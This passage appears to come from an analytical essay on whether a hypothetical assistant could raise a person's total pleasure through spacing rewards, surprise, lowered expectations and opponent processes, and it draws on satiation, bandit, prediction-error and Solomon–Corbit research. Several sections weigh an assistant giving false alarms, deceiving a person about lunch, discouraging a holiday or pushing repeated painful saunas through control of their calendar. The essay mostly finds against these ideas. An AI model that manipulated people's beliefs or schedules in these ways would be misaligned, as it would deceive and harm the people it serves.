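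The paper doesn't give the net totals of these two plans, but they follow from its equations. The 26 units add 5.1, the four empty periods subtract 10.7, and the final 74 units add 12.0, for a total of about 6.4. Saving everything for the end gives 10, because a person who has never had the reward doesn't miss it. The plan with the higher peak therefore has a total more than a third lower. Even if craving didn't fade at all between periods (γ = 1), relieving it would add back exactly as much pleasure as building it up had taken away, so the assistant would only break even.

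Baucells and Sarin recommend a few days of simple living before an anniversary outing, to make the outing more enjoyable. That may well be good advice for a memorable evening, but the assistant has a different aim.

### Spacing a single reward

A simpler calculation leaves out the baseline and depends only on how enjoyment recovers with rest. Let f(n) be the pleasure of a use that comes n days after the last one, so that n = 1 means daily use. If days without use feel neutral, the average pleasure per day is f(n)/n, and the best gap is the n that maximizes it.

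Suppose recovery is fast at first, with f(n) = 10(1 − 0.5ⁿ), so each further day of rest restores half of what is still missing. Or suppose it is slow at first, and a use gives 1 after one day, 5 after two, 9 after three and 10 after four.

| Days since last use | Fast at first: each use | Fast at first: daily average | Slow at first: each use | Slow at first: daily average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
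| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 2.92 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 2.34 | 10 | 2.5 |

An extra day of rest raises average daily pleasure only if it increases enjoyment per use by a larger proportion than it lengthens the gap between uses. In the fast case, every extra day lowers the average. For example, the person enjoys a weekly treat almost twice as much as a daily one but has it only a seventh as often. In the slow case, using the reward every third day is best, because a person who uses it daily doesn't have time to recover between uses.

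Baucells and Sarin's satiation model behaves like the fast case. With a square-root utility function and half of satiation carrying over each day (γ = 0.5), a unit gives 0.41 when taken daily, 0.58 every second day and 0.69 every third, so the daily averages are 0.41, 0.29 and 0.23. Satiation alone therefore doesn't justify rationing something the assistant can supply freely. Rationing raises the total only if enjoyment recovers slowly at first or each use has a drawback, such as effort or after-effects. If such drawbacks subtract 4 units from each use in the fast case, the daily averages become 1, 1.75 and 1.58, and every second day is best.

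Suppose the assistant is limited to ten uses over thirty days, and enjoyment recovers as in the fast case. Even spacing gives 8.75 per use, a total of 87.5. Alternating gaps of one and five days gives only 73.4, because the long gaps gain less than the short ones lose. Even spacing gives the highest total under any recovery curve of this shape. But thirty daily uses would give 150, so the benefit of even spacing is not a reason to limit the supply.

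When recovery is slow at first, the assistant may get a higher total by leaving some of its supply unused. Over six days, three uses spaced two days apart give a total of 15, while two uses spaced three days apart give 18.

All of this assumes that nobody minds the empty days. As with the delayed lunch, a gap involves suffering only if the person feels the absence. If each empty day brings k units of displeasure, the average over a three-day cycle in the slow case falls to (9 − 2k)/3, which is still higher than with daily use as long as k is below 3.

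Before rationing a reward, the assistant needs to know how quickly enjoyment recovers in the first days after a use, whether supply is short, what other downsides each use has, and how the person feels between uses. If enjoyment recovers quickly at first, supply is plentiful and use has no other downsides, the assistant should give the reward every day.

### Filling the gap with something else

The assistant can also fill the gap with a different reward while the first one recovers, so the person never goes without. If two equally good rewards both recover as in the fast case, alternating them supplies a pleasure of 7.5 every day, compared with 5 from either one alone. Rotating three supplies 8.75.

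Computer scientists study a version of this problem. In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options to collect as much reward as it can. *Recharging Bandits*, Immorlica's talk on her work with Kleinberg, introduces options whose expected payout rises with the time since they were last chosen, though each further day of rest adds less than the one before, as in the fast case. According to *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (2023), Immorlica and Kleinberg give a method that can get as close as desired to the best schedule.

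In *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2021) do not require recovery to be fastest at the start, so their results also cover rewards that recover slowly at first. Their algorithm searches among schedules that play each arm at regular intervals, and it guarantees at least a quarter of the best possible reward. Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai (2022) note in *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* that finding the best schedule is NP-hard even when the recovery curves are known, which means that no known efficient method works in every case.

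These results concern how to divide turns among several rewards. While the agent leaves one reward alone, it collects another, and the models subtract nothing for missing the first, so the results support variety much more than deprivation.

Baucells and Sarin do include the displeasure of missing something. In their example, a person chooses between A and B in each of ten periods. A is better but satiates and slowly becomes a habit, while B does neither. Someone who always picks whichever is better at the moment chooses A every time and gets a total of 3.91. The best plan switches to B in the second, fourth and sixth periods and gets 4.16. The first switch yields 0.29 instead of 0.42 in the second period, but it lets A recover, so the third period yields 0.54 instead of 0.39.

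The best plan stops switching after the sixth period because the person comes to count on A and misses it more when it is withheld. B would be worth 0.33 to someone who didn't miss A. Missing A lowers that to 0.29 in the second period and, for someone who keeps alternating, to 0.09 by the eighth. Strict alternation between A and B still yields a total of 4.12, which is close to the best plan's total here.

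The best amount of variety depends on the same two speeds. Baucells and Sarin find that, with three equally good rewards, a person should rotate all three if habits form very slowly, alternate two and never start the third if habits form somewhat faster, and stay with one if they form faster still.

Consumption can also rise and fall without any drop in pleasure. In one economic model of choice over time, a person enjoys today's consumption together with a leftover share of yesterday's. The best path then alternates between higher and lower consumption, with swings that shrink over time. If half of yesterday's consumption carries over, a person who consumes 10 on the first day needs only 5 on the second to get the same pleasure, then 7.5, 6.25 and 6.9, settling near 6.7. An observer who saw only the person's consumption would count the second day as deprivation.

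### Do breaks make experiences better?

Several experiments have tested whether gaps restore enjoyment. In experiments by Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, described in NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, people tired of chocolates or video games more slowly when the intervals between them were longer. Nelson and Meyvis (2008) tested breaks within an experience. *Give It Up* (Quoidbach and Dunn, 2013) describes one of their studies, in which people rated a three-minute massage more favourably, and would pay more to repeat it, when it had a 20-second break in the middle.

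Participants rated the massage. For the break to raise total pleasure as well, it has to make up for any enjoyment lost during its 20 seconds. If the break feels neutral and replaces massage the person would have enjoyed, the remaining 90 seconds must feel at least 22 percent better than they would have without it. A favourable rating doesn't show whether they did.

Breaks made unpleasant experiences more irritating, although people chose to have them, according to the abstract of the 2008 paper, reprinted in the blog post *Believe it or not, it's interruption*. *Commercials make TV more enjoyable*, in Maclean's, gives the example of vacuum-cleaner noise, which listeners found worse after a pause. If the assistant can't avoid an unpleasant experience, splitting it up may add to the displeasure.

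*Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions* (Nelson, Meyvis and Galak, 2009) reports six studies on advertising breaks. In the first, 87 undergraduates watched an episode of the sitcom *Taxi* with or without its commercials, then rated their preference between *Taxi* and a similar show from −5 to +5, with positive scores favouring *Taxi*. Those who saw the commercials averaged +0.92 and the others averaged −0.90, a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. Another 74 students, who only read about the two versions, predicted the opposite.

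The contrast with a dull advertisement might explain this, so the second study used an advertisement that people liked about as much as the programme. Among 102 students, a short cartoon still scored 5.38 on a seven-point scale with the break and 4.47 without it. In the third study, all 140 students saw a film about ducks and the same two advertisements. The film scored 4.13 on a nine-point scale when the advertisements interrupted it and 3.54 when they came before and after it.

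These scores don't include how viewers felt during the advertisements. In a pretest for the first study, two-thirds of viewers preferred clips of *Taxi* to its commercials, so the breaks probably lowered pleasure while they lasted. The sixth study collected ratings at six points during a music video, but not during the advertisements. Breaks helped only with a video people otherwise tired of, which scored 5.35 with breaks and 3.41 without.

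The fourth study comes closest to measuring the whole period. About 130 students watched two short nature films, either one after the other or with the halves interleaved, and rated the experience overall. They gave the interleaved version 5.20 and the other 4.62. Both groups saw the same footage, with nothing dull added, so the improvement came from switching between two pleasant things. This is a small-scale version of the assistant's alternation of two rewards.

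The finding that advertising breaks make television more enjoyable has not replicated well. FORRT's entry on *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, part of an online atlas of replications, records an attempt by Leahy and colleagues (2019). They found no significant difference with 380 participants and a significant difference in the opposite direction with 1,125. In the fifth of the original studies, Nelson and colleagues had also found that viewers aged 36 and over liked the cartoon slightly less with a break. The larger replication sample deserves more weight than the original studies, which each had far fewer people, so the assistant has little reason to expect that interrupting a programme will improve it.

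### A week without chocolate

Quoidbach and Dunn tested a longer gap that people might feel. They had 55 students at the University of British Columbia taste a piece of chocolate in the laboratory on two visits a week apart. Between visits, they randomly assigned 16 to eat no chocolate and gave 18 about two pounds of it, asking them to eat as much as they comfortably could. The other 21 received no instructions.

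After the second tasting, the students rated their mood on ten adjectives, such as "enthusiastic", on a scale from 1 to 5. The abstainers averaged 3.07, the control group 2.64 and the group with plenty 2.56. The abstainers also savoured the chocolate more, scoring 5.08 out of 7 against 4.31 and 4.03. A student's group accounted for about 11 percent of the remaining variation in mood and 21 percent in savouring. But the abstainers didn't enjoy the second tasting significantly more than their first. The other two groups savoured the chocolate less the second time, so abstaining seems mainly to have prevented a decline.

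Nobody measured mood during the week. The control group ate chocolate on more than three days that week on average, while the abstainers ate almost none, so the abstainers' one better tasting has to make up for about three days of ordinary chocolate as well as any craving. If the improvement of 0.43 points over the control group lasted a full hour, an average drop in mood of 0.003 points over the other 167 hours would cancel it, and no questionnaire could detect a drop that small.

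Indirect evidence suggests that the week was unpleasant for some students. Nine more came to the first visit and never returned, and seven of them were in the abstaining group, about three in ten of the people assigned to it. They may have broken the rule or just been busy. Quoidbach and Dunn suggest that giving things up may suit some people better than others. If the students who left were the ones who found abstaining hardest, the results come mainly from people who hardly missed the chocolate and so lost little pleasure during the week.

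Even with a full record of the week, the assistant wouldn't know how long to make the gap. Seven days without chocolate might restore no more enjoyment than two. To choose, it would need to know how much people enjoy chocolate after gaps of several lengths, and how they feel on each day in between.

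## Whether surprise and low expectations raise the total

Besides leaving gaps between rewards, the assistant can make the rewards unpredictable. Suppose it serves lunch every day at noon. It could serve a lunch worth 10 each time, or toss a coin each morning and serve one worth 16 on heads and 4 on tails. Both options average 10. Would the person enjoy the month more with the coin toss?

The answer depends on prediction error, the difference between what someone receives or learns and what they expected. A person who expects 10 has an error of +6 on a good day and −6 on a bad one. In the earlier models, the baseline followed what the person had received. If the baseline is an expectation, the assistant could also lower it just by talking, without withholding food.

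### Happiness during a gambling task

The best-known evidence that prediction errors drive momentary happiness comes from *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014). In a brain scanner, 26 people made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Anyone who gambled waited six seconds for the result. After every two or three choices, participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. Their money grew from £20 to £28.51 on average, but their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a change small enough to be due to chance.

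Rutledge and colleagues modelled each rating as a constant plus the fading effects of recent choices. A certain choice contributes in proportion to its amount. A gamble contributes in proportion to its expected value (the average of its two outcomes) and then to the prediction error when the result appears. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the fitted weights, with happiness measured in standard deviations:

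effect of a certain amount = 0.52 × amount

effect of a gamble = 0.35 × expected value + 0.80 × prediction error.

Each effect shrinks to 61 percent of its size with every further choice, so a reward from five choices ago has 8 percent of the influence of one just received. The model explained about 47 percent of the variation in a typical person's ratings.

Over many gambles the prediction errors average out to zero, which leaves a weight of 0.35 per unit of expected value, compared with 0.52 per unit of certain reward. On these weights, the assistant should stop using the coin. The size of the gap is uncertain because it comes from 26 people who chose their own gambles, but the weights give no reason to prefer unpredictable rewards.

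Lower expectations raise the total if the result stays the same. If E is the expected value and R the result, a gamble contributes 0.35E + 0.80(R − E), or 0.80R − 0.45E. Expecting one unit less therefore adds 0.80 through surprise and removes 0.35 through having less to look forward to, a net gain of 0.45. A further experiment supports the idea that looking forward is itself pleasant. In it, 21 people saw only half of their gamble results, and higher expected values still made them happier when they never saw the outcome.

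Rutledge and colleagues then put a shorter version of the task in a phone game, which 18,420 unpaid people played for points. They split the players into 92 groups, and all three weights were positive in every group. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021) reported a preregistered replication in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*. It mostly confirmed the results, according to FORRT's entry on the original study.

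The phone data don't clearly show whether happiness depends on prediction errors or on rewards alone. Daswani and Leike reanalysed 17,658 of the players and found that the Rutledge model's predictions correlated with happiness at 0.60 on average, while a model that used only the points won reached 0.59. Expected values in the game were close to zero, so prediction errors and rewards were nearly equal. The experiment with hidden results separates the two better, because people who had just seen a result were happier when the reward was larger and when they had expected less.

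In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 participants repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points a win by each car was worth, which varied at random, but people had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. Their happiness varied with whether they won and how likely the win had seemed. The number of points hardly affected happiness, although it strongly affected which car people chose. In one version of the task, the better car changed every 20 races, and recent wins and losses alone predicted happiness as well as prediction errors did, so expectations may matter less when people can't form reliable ones.

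Participants were also happier when the better car stayed the same, at 55.0 against 49.5. This is only weak evidence against unpredictability, because they also made better choices in the stable version. Losses moved happiness more than wins did, but this needn't mean that a loss hurts more than an equally surprising win pleases. For someone who expects to win 80 percent of the time, a win is a prediction error of only +0.2, while a loss is an error of −0.8.

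All these studies involve small stakes and a few minutes or an hour of play. They also use money or points, which have no taste, whereas a good sandwich presumably remains pleasant even when the person fully expected it.

### Why a well-informed person breaks even

Daswani and Leike wanted a definition of happiness for reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. Their proposal is

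happiness = r + d·V(after) − V(before).

Here r is the reward just received, V is the agent's estimate of all its future reward, and d is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Computer scientists call this quantity the temporal difference error. It has two parts: the "payout", which is the reward minus the reward the agent expected, and the "good news", which is the change in what the agent expects from the future. In one of the paper's examples, Mary gets a free drink on a budget flight just as the crew announces that the engines have failed. Her payout is positive, but the news is so bad that she is unhappy overall.

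Daswani and Leike use "pleasure" only for the reward itself and set aside whether an agent feels anything. Their results apply to the assistant's score only to the extent that a person's momentary pleasure behaves like the prediction error.

They prove that an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero. Happiness here is r + d·V(after) minus the agent's earlier estimate, V(before). That estimate is by definition the average of r + d·V(after) over everything that could happen next, so the difference averages zero. This holds in every situation and whatever the agent does, so no timetable or lottery can raise the average. The coin-toss lunches give +6 and −6 equally often, which averages zero. If losses count twice as much as gains, the average is −3 a day.

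A person's total can rise above zero through luck, which evens out, or through pessimism, meaning an expectation lower than the truth. Pessimism can backfire, though, because it also affects what an agent tries. Daswani and Leike describe an agent that can stay where it is and get nothing, or take a reward of −1 to move somewhere that yields 2 at every step. With d = 0.5 the move is worth 1 overall, but the agent starts out believing that it is worth almost nothing, the same as staying. If it ranks the move just below staying, it never goes, and its happiness stays at zero. If it ranks the move just above staying, it goes. It then has a disappointment of about 1, followed by a pleasant surprise of about 2 and smaller ones as its estimate catches up. With their learning rate of 0.1, these pleasant surprises add up to about 40. Similarly, if the assistant persuades a person that every new restaurant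 is dreadful, that person will stay at home.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, adds the errors up over time. He is interested in how an agent could choose its own goals, and suggests that it pursue whatever promises the largest sum of future prediction errors. When the discounted errors are added, the intermediate estimates cancel, as the intermediate baselines did when the gaps were added up. What remains is

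expected sum of prediction errors = true value − estimated value.

An agent that maximized this sum for a person would look for things the person underrates. But the formula assumes that the person's estimate stays fixed, or nearly fixed, while the errors accumulate. Suppose someone expects lunches worth 20 and gets lunches worth 100. If their estimate never changes, they have a pleasant surprise of 80 every day. If they instead close half the gap each day, the surprises are 80, 40, 20 and so on, shrinking toward zero, with an undiscounted total of 160. To repeat the gain, the agent would have to lower the expectation again. Doing that with bad lunches, at the same speed of learning, would produce disappointments totaling 160 and cancel the gain, as in the simplest model of the baseline.

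Gershman also considers an agent that values both reward and surprise, so a higher expectation cancels only part of the benefit of a better outcome. The Rutledge weights have this form. A fully expected reward still adds 0.35 per unit, so a well-informed person still gains from better lunches.

### The false alarm

The assistant could try to lower expectations without serving a bad lunch. Suppose a person expects a lunch worth 100. At eleven, the assistant tells them the kitchen has had a problem and to expect 20. At noon, the lunch worth 100 arrives. The prediction errors are −80 at eleven and +80 at noon, which sum to zero. If negative errors count twice as much as positive ones, the sum is −80.

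Someone who had expected 20 all along would get +80. The table compares the three cases. Its last column uses the Rutledge weights, with 0.35 per unit for looking forward, and assumes the bad news at eleven counts as a prediction error like any other.

| Lunch is worth 100 in each case | Errors only | Errors, loss weight 2 | Rutledge weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects 100 throughout | 0 | 0 | 35 |
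| Expects 100, then hears 20 | 0 | −80 | 7 |
| Expects 20 throughout | +80 | +80 | 71 |

With the Rutledge weights, the false alarm leaves the person 28 worse off than if the assistant had kept quiet, because they spent the last hour looking forward to a lunch worth 20 instead of 100. The person who always expected 20 also misses out on that 28, but gains 64 from the surprise. The gain therefore comes from an expectation that was low from the start. An assistant can't create that in a person who already expects 100. It can keep quiet about a treat someone doesn't know about, which doesn't require making them feel worse first.

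Rutledge and colleagues say their model predicts that passengers would be pleased on balance by news of a one-hour delay if they had first heard a false alarm that there was a 50 percent chance of a six-hour delay. Counting each hour as a loss of one unit, the expected delay of three hours contributes 0.35 × −3 = −1.05, and the better news then contributes 0.80 × 2 = +1.60, for a total of +0.55. Announcing the one-hour delay at the start would give −0.52. Without these weights, the prediction errors are −3 and then +2, which sum to −1, the loss from the delay itself.

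The disagreement arises because the fitted equation weights the two announcements differently, subtracting 0.35 an hour for the frightening announcement and adding 0.80 an hour for the reprieve. But in the experiment, each gamble appeared on the screen with its odds and was over six seconds later, so nobody had their hopes dashed. The 0.35 is therefore a poor guide to the feelings of passengers who planned to leave on time and then spend half an hour believing they may lose the day. Rutledge and colleagues add that raising the prospect of a long delay might have other bad consequences for the airline.

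The false alarm could raise total pleasure under either of two other assumptions. First, people may believe a warning at once but take several good lunches to recover their confidence. If they close half the gap each day, the warning gives −80 and the following lunches give +160. The net gain is 80 with a loss weight (λ) of 1 and zero with a loss weight of 2. Second, the good news could arrive in pieces. If each change in expectation feels as strong as the square root of its size, a fall of 80 followed by four rises of 20 gives 17.9 − 8.9λ, which is positive when λ is below 2.

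Duraj and He (2019), in *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News*, study a kind, far-sighted sender who knows the outcome and wants the listener to feel as well as possible along the way. When the outcome is bad, the sender is tempted to give false hope. Suppose the listener thinks a treat has a 25 percent chance and the sender knows it isn't coming. On the square-root rule, telling the truth lowers the total by 0.50λ. A lie that raises the listener's estimate to 50 percent adds 0.50 now and subtracts 0.71λ later, so lying is better if the loss weight λ is below about 2.4. A listener who understands this stops believing good news, and in their model the messages then carry no information unless the listener is loss averse enough to make lying unattractive.

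A person who has had a few false alarms would presumably discount warnings in the same way. An honest assistant's warnings have to come true as often as it implies, so on average they can't make the person expect less than what happens. False alarms can therefore raise total pleasure only if the assistant keeps deceiving the person and the person never notices.

### Changes of belief that please in both directions

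So far, bad news has always counted against the total, but it could add to the total if people enjoy having their beliefs change in either direction. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) make this assumption in *Suspense and Surprise* to explain why people enjoy mystery novels, sports and casinos. In their model, a moment has more surprise the further the audience's belief has just moved, and more suspense the more that belief is likely to move next. A tennis match in which the lead keeps changing has a lot of both.

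On this account, releasing information gradually is best, and a spoiler is the worst thing an author can do. If two outcomes are equally likely, announcing the result in one step gives a surprise of 0.71 in Ely and colleagues' basic version. Moving the odds to 75–25 either way before announcing the result gives an average total of 0.88. In their most suspenseful plot, suspense stays constant, twists become larger and less likely over time, and the answer comes only at the end.

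Other theories of news imply nearly the reverse. Duraj and He point out that if people simply weigh bad news more heavily than good, they do best to learn everything at once. With diminishing sensitivity, the best choice depends on how the news arrives. Suppose there is dessert only if two coins both land heads. Someone who watches each toss sees the chance go from 25 percent to 50 and then 100, or drop to zero. If each change in the chance is felt as its square root, and losses count as much as gains, watching averages 0, while hearing only the final result averages −0.16. A person who gets dessert unless both coins land heads would do better not to watch, because watching splits the bad news into pieces.

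Some evidence suggests that suspense is real. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reports that Ely and colleagues' definition of suspense helped explain people's feelings in a card game based on blackjack. In *Unscripted drama*, Forrest, Tena and colleagues (2019) found that suspense and surprise partly drove minute-by-minute television audiences for English Premier League football, although choosing to keep watching is only indirect evidence of enjoyment. People may also like being right. According to *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*, studies of perception link successful prediction with positive feeling.

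Ely and colleagues limit their theory to cases where the stakes are neither too low nor too high. Someone with nothing at stake has little to be excited about, and someone awaiting the result of surgery isn't in the mood for entertainment. For a hungry person, a week of not knowing whether lunch will come at all is probably more like waiting for that result than like watching tennis.

Suspense doesn't require a bad outcome, either. The assistant can choose between two equally good lunches by coin toss and reveal the choice at the table. The person's belief about which lunch is coming changes as much as it would if one of them were bread and water. So even if people do enjoy suspense, that is only a reason for the assistant to hide which lunch is coming, not to make either lunch worse.

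### Why people keep checking

Unpredictable rewards have a reputation for holding people's attention, but learning alone can produce this behaviour, so it doesn't show that people enjoy them more. If someone has found a dessert in the kitchen every day, one empty plate is good evidence that something has changed. If the dessert appeared at random one day in four, five empty days in a row would happen by chance 24 percent of the time, and ten in a row 6 percent of the time. It therefore makes sense to keep checking for a while after the random desserts have stopped, however much the person enjoyed them.

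In a 1974 experiment that Gershman describes, pigeons chose between an option that always delivered food and one that delivered it half the time. In the uncertain option, a green light meant that food was coming and a red light meant that it wasn't. The pigeons preferred the uncertain option, even though it gave them half as much food. When the lights no longer predicted anything, the pigeons strongly preferred the certain option. Gershman tentatively suggests that they expected less food than they got, so informative lights were good news on average. That would make the uncertain option more pleasant if pigeons feel prediction errors as pleasure, but their choices alone can't establish that they do. In Blain and Rutledge's car races, for example, the size of the prize guided people's choices but had little effect on their mood.

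Under the prediction-error account, randomness adds no pleasure beyond the desserts themselves for a person who knows the odds. If a dessert is worth 1 and appears on average one day in four, each empty plate gives an error of −0.25 and each dessert gives +0.75. The errors from three empty plates and one dessert sum to zero, or to −0.75 if disappointments count double. A year of daily checks includes about 90 such sets of four.

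## Pains that leave pleasure behind, and pleasures that leave pain

A pain might also lead to pleasure without changing what the person is used to or expects. *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (Solomon and Corbit, 1974) proposes that the brain counters most strong feelings, good or bad, with a slow, opposite reaction that outlasts whatever set it off and grows with repetition. If the theory is right, the assistant might book someone into a painfully hot sauna every day, because the good feeling afterwards could come to outweigh the pain of the heat.

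### Two processes and their difference

Solomon and Corbit borrowed the idea from a theory of colour vision. A person who looks at a red light for half a minute sees the red fade, then sees a green afterimage when the light goes off. In Solomon and Corbit's theory of feelings, the direct response to a painful or pleasant stimulus is an a-process, which begins at once, follows the strength of the stimulus and ends when the stimulus ends. The a-process also sets off a b-process with the opposite feeling, which builds up and fades slowly. The person's feeling at each moment is the difference between the two.

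The feeling is therefore strongest at the start, before b builds up, and then weakens to a steady level while the stimulus continues. When the stimulus stops, a vanishes and the person feels only b until it fades. *How absent negativity relates to affect and motivation* explains that, on this theory, relief is the b-process that persists after a pain.

Repetition leaves a unchanged, but b starts sooner, becomes stronger and lasts longer. With disuse, b shrinks again. The table applies this to four minutes in a sauna, using invented numbers in which negative values are displeasure.

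| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a-process | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| b-process, first visit | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Felt, first visit | −10 | −8 | −7 | −6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| b-process, after many | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Felt, after many | −6 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 20 |

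Let k be the total size of b divided by the total size of a. On the first visit, k is 15/40, or 0.375, and after many visits it is 1.5. Because the person feels the difference between a and b, the whole episode adds up to

net total = (1 − k) × primary feeling,

where the primary feeling is the total of a. When k is 1, every episode sums to zero, as it does in the simplest model of an adapting baseline. This theory can give a different answer because k can be above or below 1 and changes with use.

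In the example, b never becomes as strong as a. Its total is larger than a's only because it builds up quickly and fades slowly. If b faded at least as fast as it built up, k could exceed 1 only if b became stronger than the pain. Someone who stayed in the sauna long enough would then start to enjoy it while still inside.

Some feelings may have no opponent process. Solomon and Corbit suggest nausea as a possible example, and perhaps some aesthetic pleasures. In these cases k is zero, so the assistant could never gain by making someone nauseous, and it could supply the unopposed pleasures as often as it liked without causing an after-reaction.

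### How long a gap keeps b small

The best evidence on timing comes from ducklings. A newly hatched duckling becomes attached to the first moving object it sees, usually its mother, and makes distress calls when the object disappears. Solomon treats the calls as a measure of the unpleasant b-process that follows the pleasure of having the object nearby.

His colleague Starr showed each of four groups of ducklings a stand-in for the mother for a total of six minutes. Three groups saw it in twelve 30-second exposures, with gaps of one, two or five minutes, and the fourth saw it without a break. Starr timed the ducklings' distress calls during the minute after each removal. With one-minute gaps, the calls increased from one removal to the next until they filled about three-quarters of the minute timed. They increased less with two-minute gaps and not at all with five-minute gaps. The ducklings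 that saw the stand-in without a break called as much after the first removal as the one-minute group did after the twelfth.

Starr called the shortest gap between exposures that keeps b from growing the critical decay duration. It is the time b needs to fall back to its original strength after an exposure. For these ducklings, it was between two and five minutes. The groups were small (three of them had seven, six and five birds), but the differences between groups were large.

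The critical duration also depends on the stimulus. When the object made honking noises, b grew even with gaps of more than five minutes between exposures. A long rest doesn't fully reset b. Starr separated ducklings from the object for several days, until they stopped calling, and b then regained its strength in fewer exposures than it had first needed. Solomon compares this to former smokers, who become addicted again faster than they did the first time.

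The assistant would have to guess the critical duration for people. Solomon and Corbit noted that after-reactions vary widely. A dog that had eaten one M&M lost interest in getting another after 15 to 30 seconds, while grief and opiate withdrawal can last for months. Spacing might therefore mean waiting minutes for one pleasure and months for another. It also may not always work. *Cognitive neurodynamics of affective disorders* presents a mathematical model in which b strengthens with repetition even when each stimulus comes after b has fully recovered, which contradicts Solomon's rule.

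### The schedule that follows

A pleasure adds to the net total when k is below 1, and a pain adds to it only when k is above 1. An agent that accepts the theory should therefore leave more than the critical duration between repetitions of a pleasure, to keep k low, and repeat a pain at shorter intervals, to raise k. Spacing pleasures here limits the displeasure that follows them, whereas in the earlier case of satiation it made the rewards taste better.

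Solomon calls this "obviously a puritan's theory" because repeated pleasures fade and create new sources of suffering, while repeated pains fade and create new sources of pleasure.

The following calculation, which is new and uses invented numbers, illustrates how long a repeated pain would take to produce enough pleasure to make up for it. Suppose each sauna session causes a primary displeasure of 10. In the first session k is 0.3, and it rises by 0.1 each session until it reaches 1.4, where it stays.

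| Session | k | Net total of the session | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −7 | −7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −4 | −22 |
| 7 | 0.9 | −1 | −28 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0 | −28 |
| 12 | 1.4 | +4 | −18 |
| 16 | 1.4 | +4 | −2 |
| 17 | 1.4 | +4 | +2 |

The eighth session is the first to break even, but by then the person has lost 28 units. The running total turns positive only at the seventeenth session. Someone who quit after a week of daily saunas would have taken all of those losses without reaching the sessions that produce a net gain.

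The result depends heavily on how high k can go. The running total turns positive at the 23rd session if k stops rising at 1.2, and at the 37th if it stops at 1.1. If k never exceeds 1, the person never recovers the early losses.

Breaks also cause losses. Suppose a long holiday returns k to 0.3, and k then rises twice as fast, by 0.2 a session, because of the savings Starr found. The person loses 16 units over the first four sessions back and needs nine sessions to make up for them, so the assistant would have a reason to discourage the holiday.

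Solomon and Corbit point out that people need an outside push, such as pressure from friends, to begin a painful activity, because nothing about the first few attempts makes them want another. An assistant that controls someone's calendar could supply that push, but it would do so during the sessions that make the person worse off.

With the same numbers, a pleasure of 10 repeated at short intervals gives 7 the first time, nothing the eighth time and −4 from the twelfth time onward, so seventeen repetitions add up to −2. If the assistant spaces the pleasure so that k stays at 0.3, each repetition gives 7 and seventeen add up to 119. Seventeen saunas add up to 2, so the theory favours well-spaced pleasures over pains, despite Solomon's remark.

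Pains can match pleasures in total pleasure only because they don't need long gaps. If the pleasure's critical duration is a week, having it once a week gives 7 units a week, while daily saunas eventually give 28. But the assistant could get 49 by rotating seven different pleasures, one each day. This works only if each pleasure has its own b-process, which isn't always true. Solomon and Corbit note that people addicted to alcohol develop a tolerance for barbiturates they have never taken, and infer that the two drugs have similar b-processes.

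How the pain ends affects the gross total but not the net total. Solomon and Corbit observe that a red light dimmed slowly enough leaves no green afterimage, because the afterimage fades along with the light. Similarly, if the sauna cools gradually, b cancels the remaining discomfort and the person never feels a distinct burst of pleasure. With k unchanged, the net total is the same as with a sudden ending. An assistant that counted only pleasure would prefer to end the heat abruptly, because a gradual ending uses some of b to reduce displeasure, which the assistant doesn't count.

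### Dogs, parachutists and saunas

Solomon and Corbit give their most precise figures for the dogs whose heart rates fell below normal after each ten-second shock. At first, a shock raised the rate by as much as 150 beats a minute in some dogs. The rate then fell below normal, often by 20 to 30 beats a minute, for 30 to 60 seconds. After several sessions, shocks barely raised the rate, but it sometimes fell more than 50 beats a minute below normal afterwards. Recovery took as long as two to five minutes.

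These figures allow a rough estimate of k for heartbeats. A rise of 150 beats a minute lasting the full ten seconds amounts to 25 extra beats. If the early drop shrinks steadily to nothing, it removes between 5 and 15 beats, so k is below 1. A later drop of 50 beats a minute removes between 50 and 125 beats. If the a-process hasn't changed, k is then between 2 and 5, which meets the theory's condition for a pain to produce more pleasure than pain.

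But heart rate doesn't directly measure pleasure, since a slow heart might indicate calm, exhaustion or the body's correction of an earlier rise. The largest rises and drops also came from individual dogs, not from averages.

The dogs' behaviour is easier to interpret. During the first shocks they screeched and struggled, and after being released they moved slowly and seemed hesitant and unfriendly. After many sessions they only whined during the shocks, and once released they rushed about, wagged their tails and jumped up on people in "a fit of joy", as the experimenters called it, that lasted several minutes. Part of the joy may have come from getting out of the harness. The early behaviour also fits the theory poorly, because the dogs showed no sign of pleasure after their first shocks. Solomon and Corbit acknowledge that their model can't yet explain why the after-reaction changes in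 kind as well as in size. If it begins as wariness, a starting value of 0.3 for k is probably too high.

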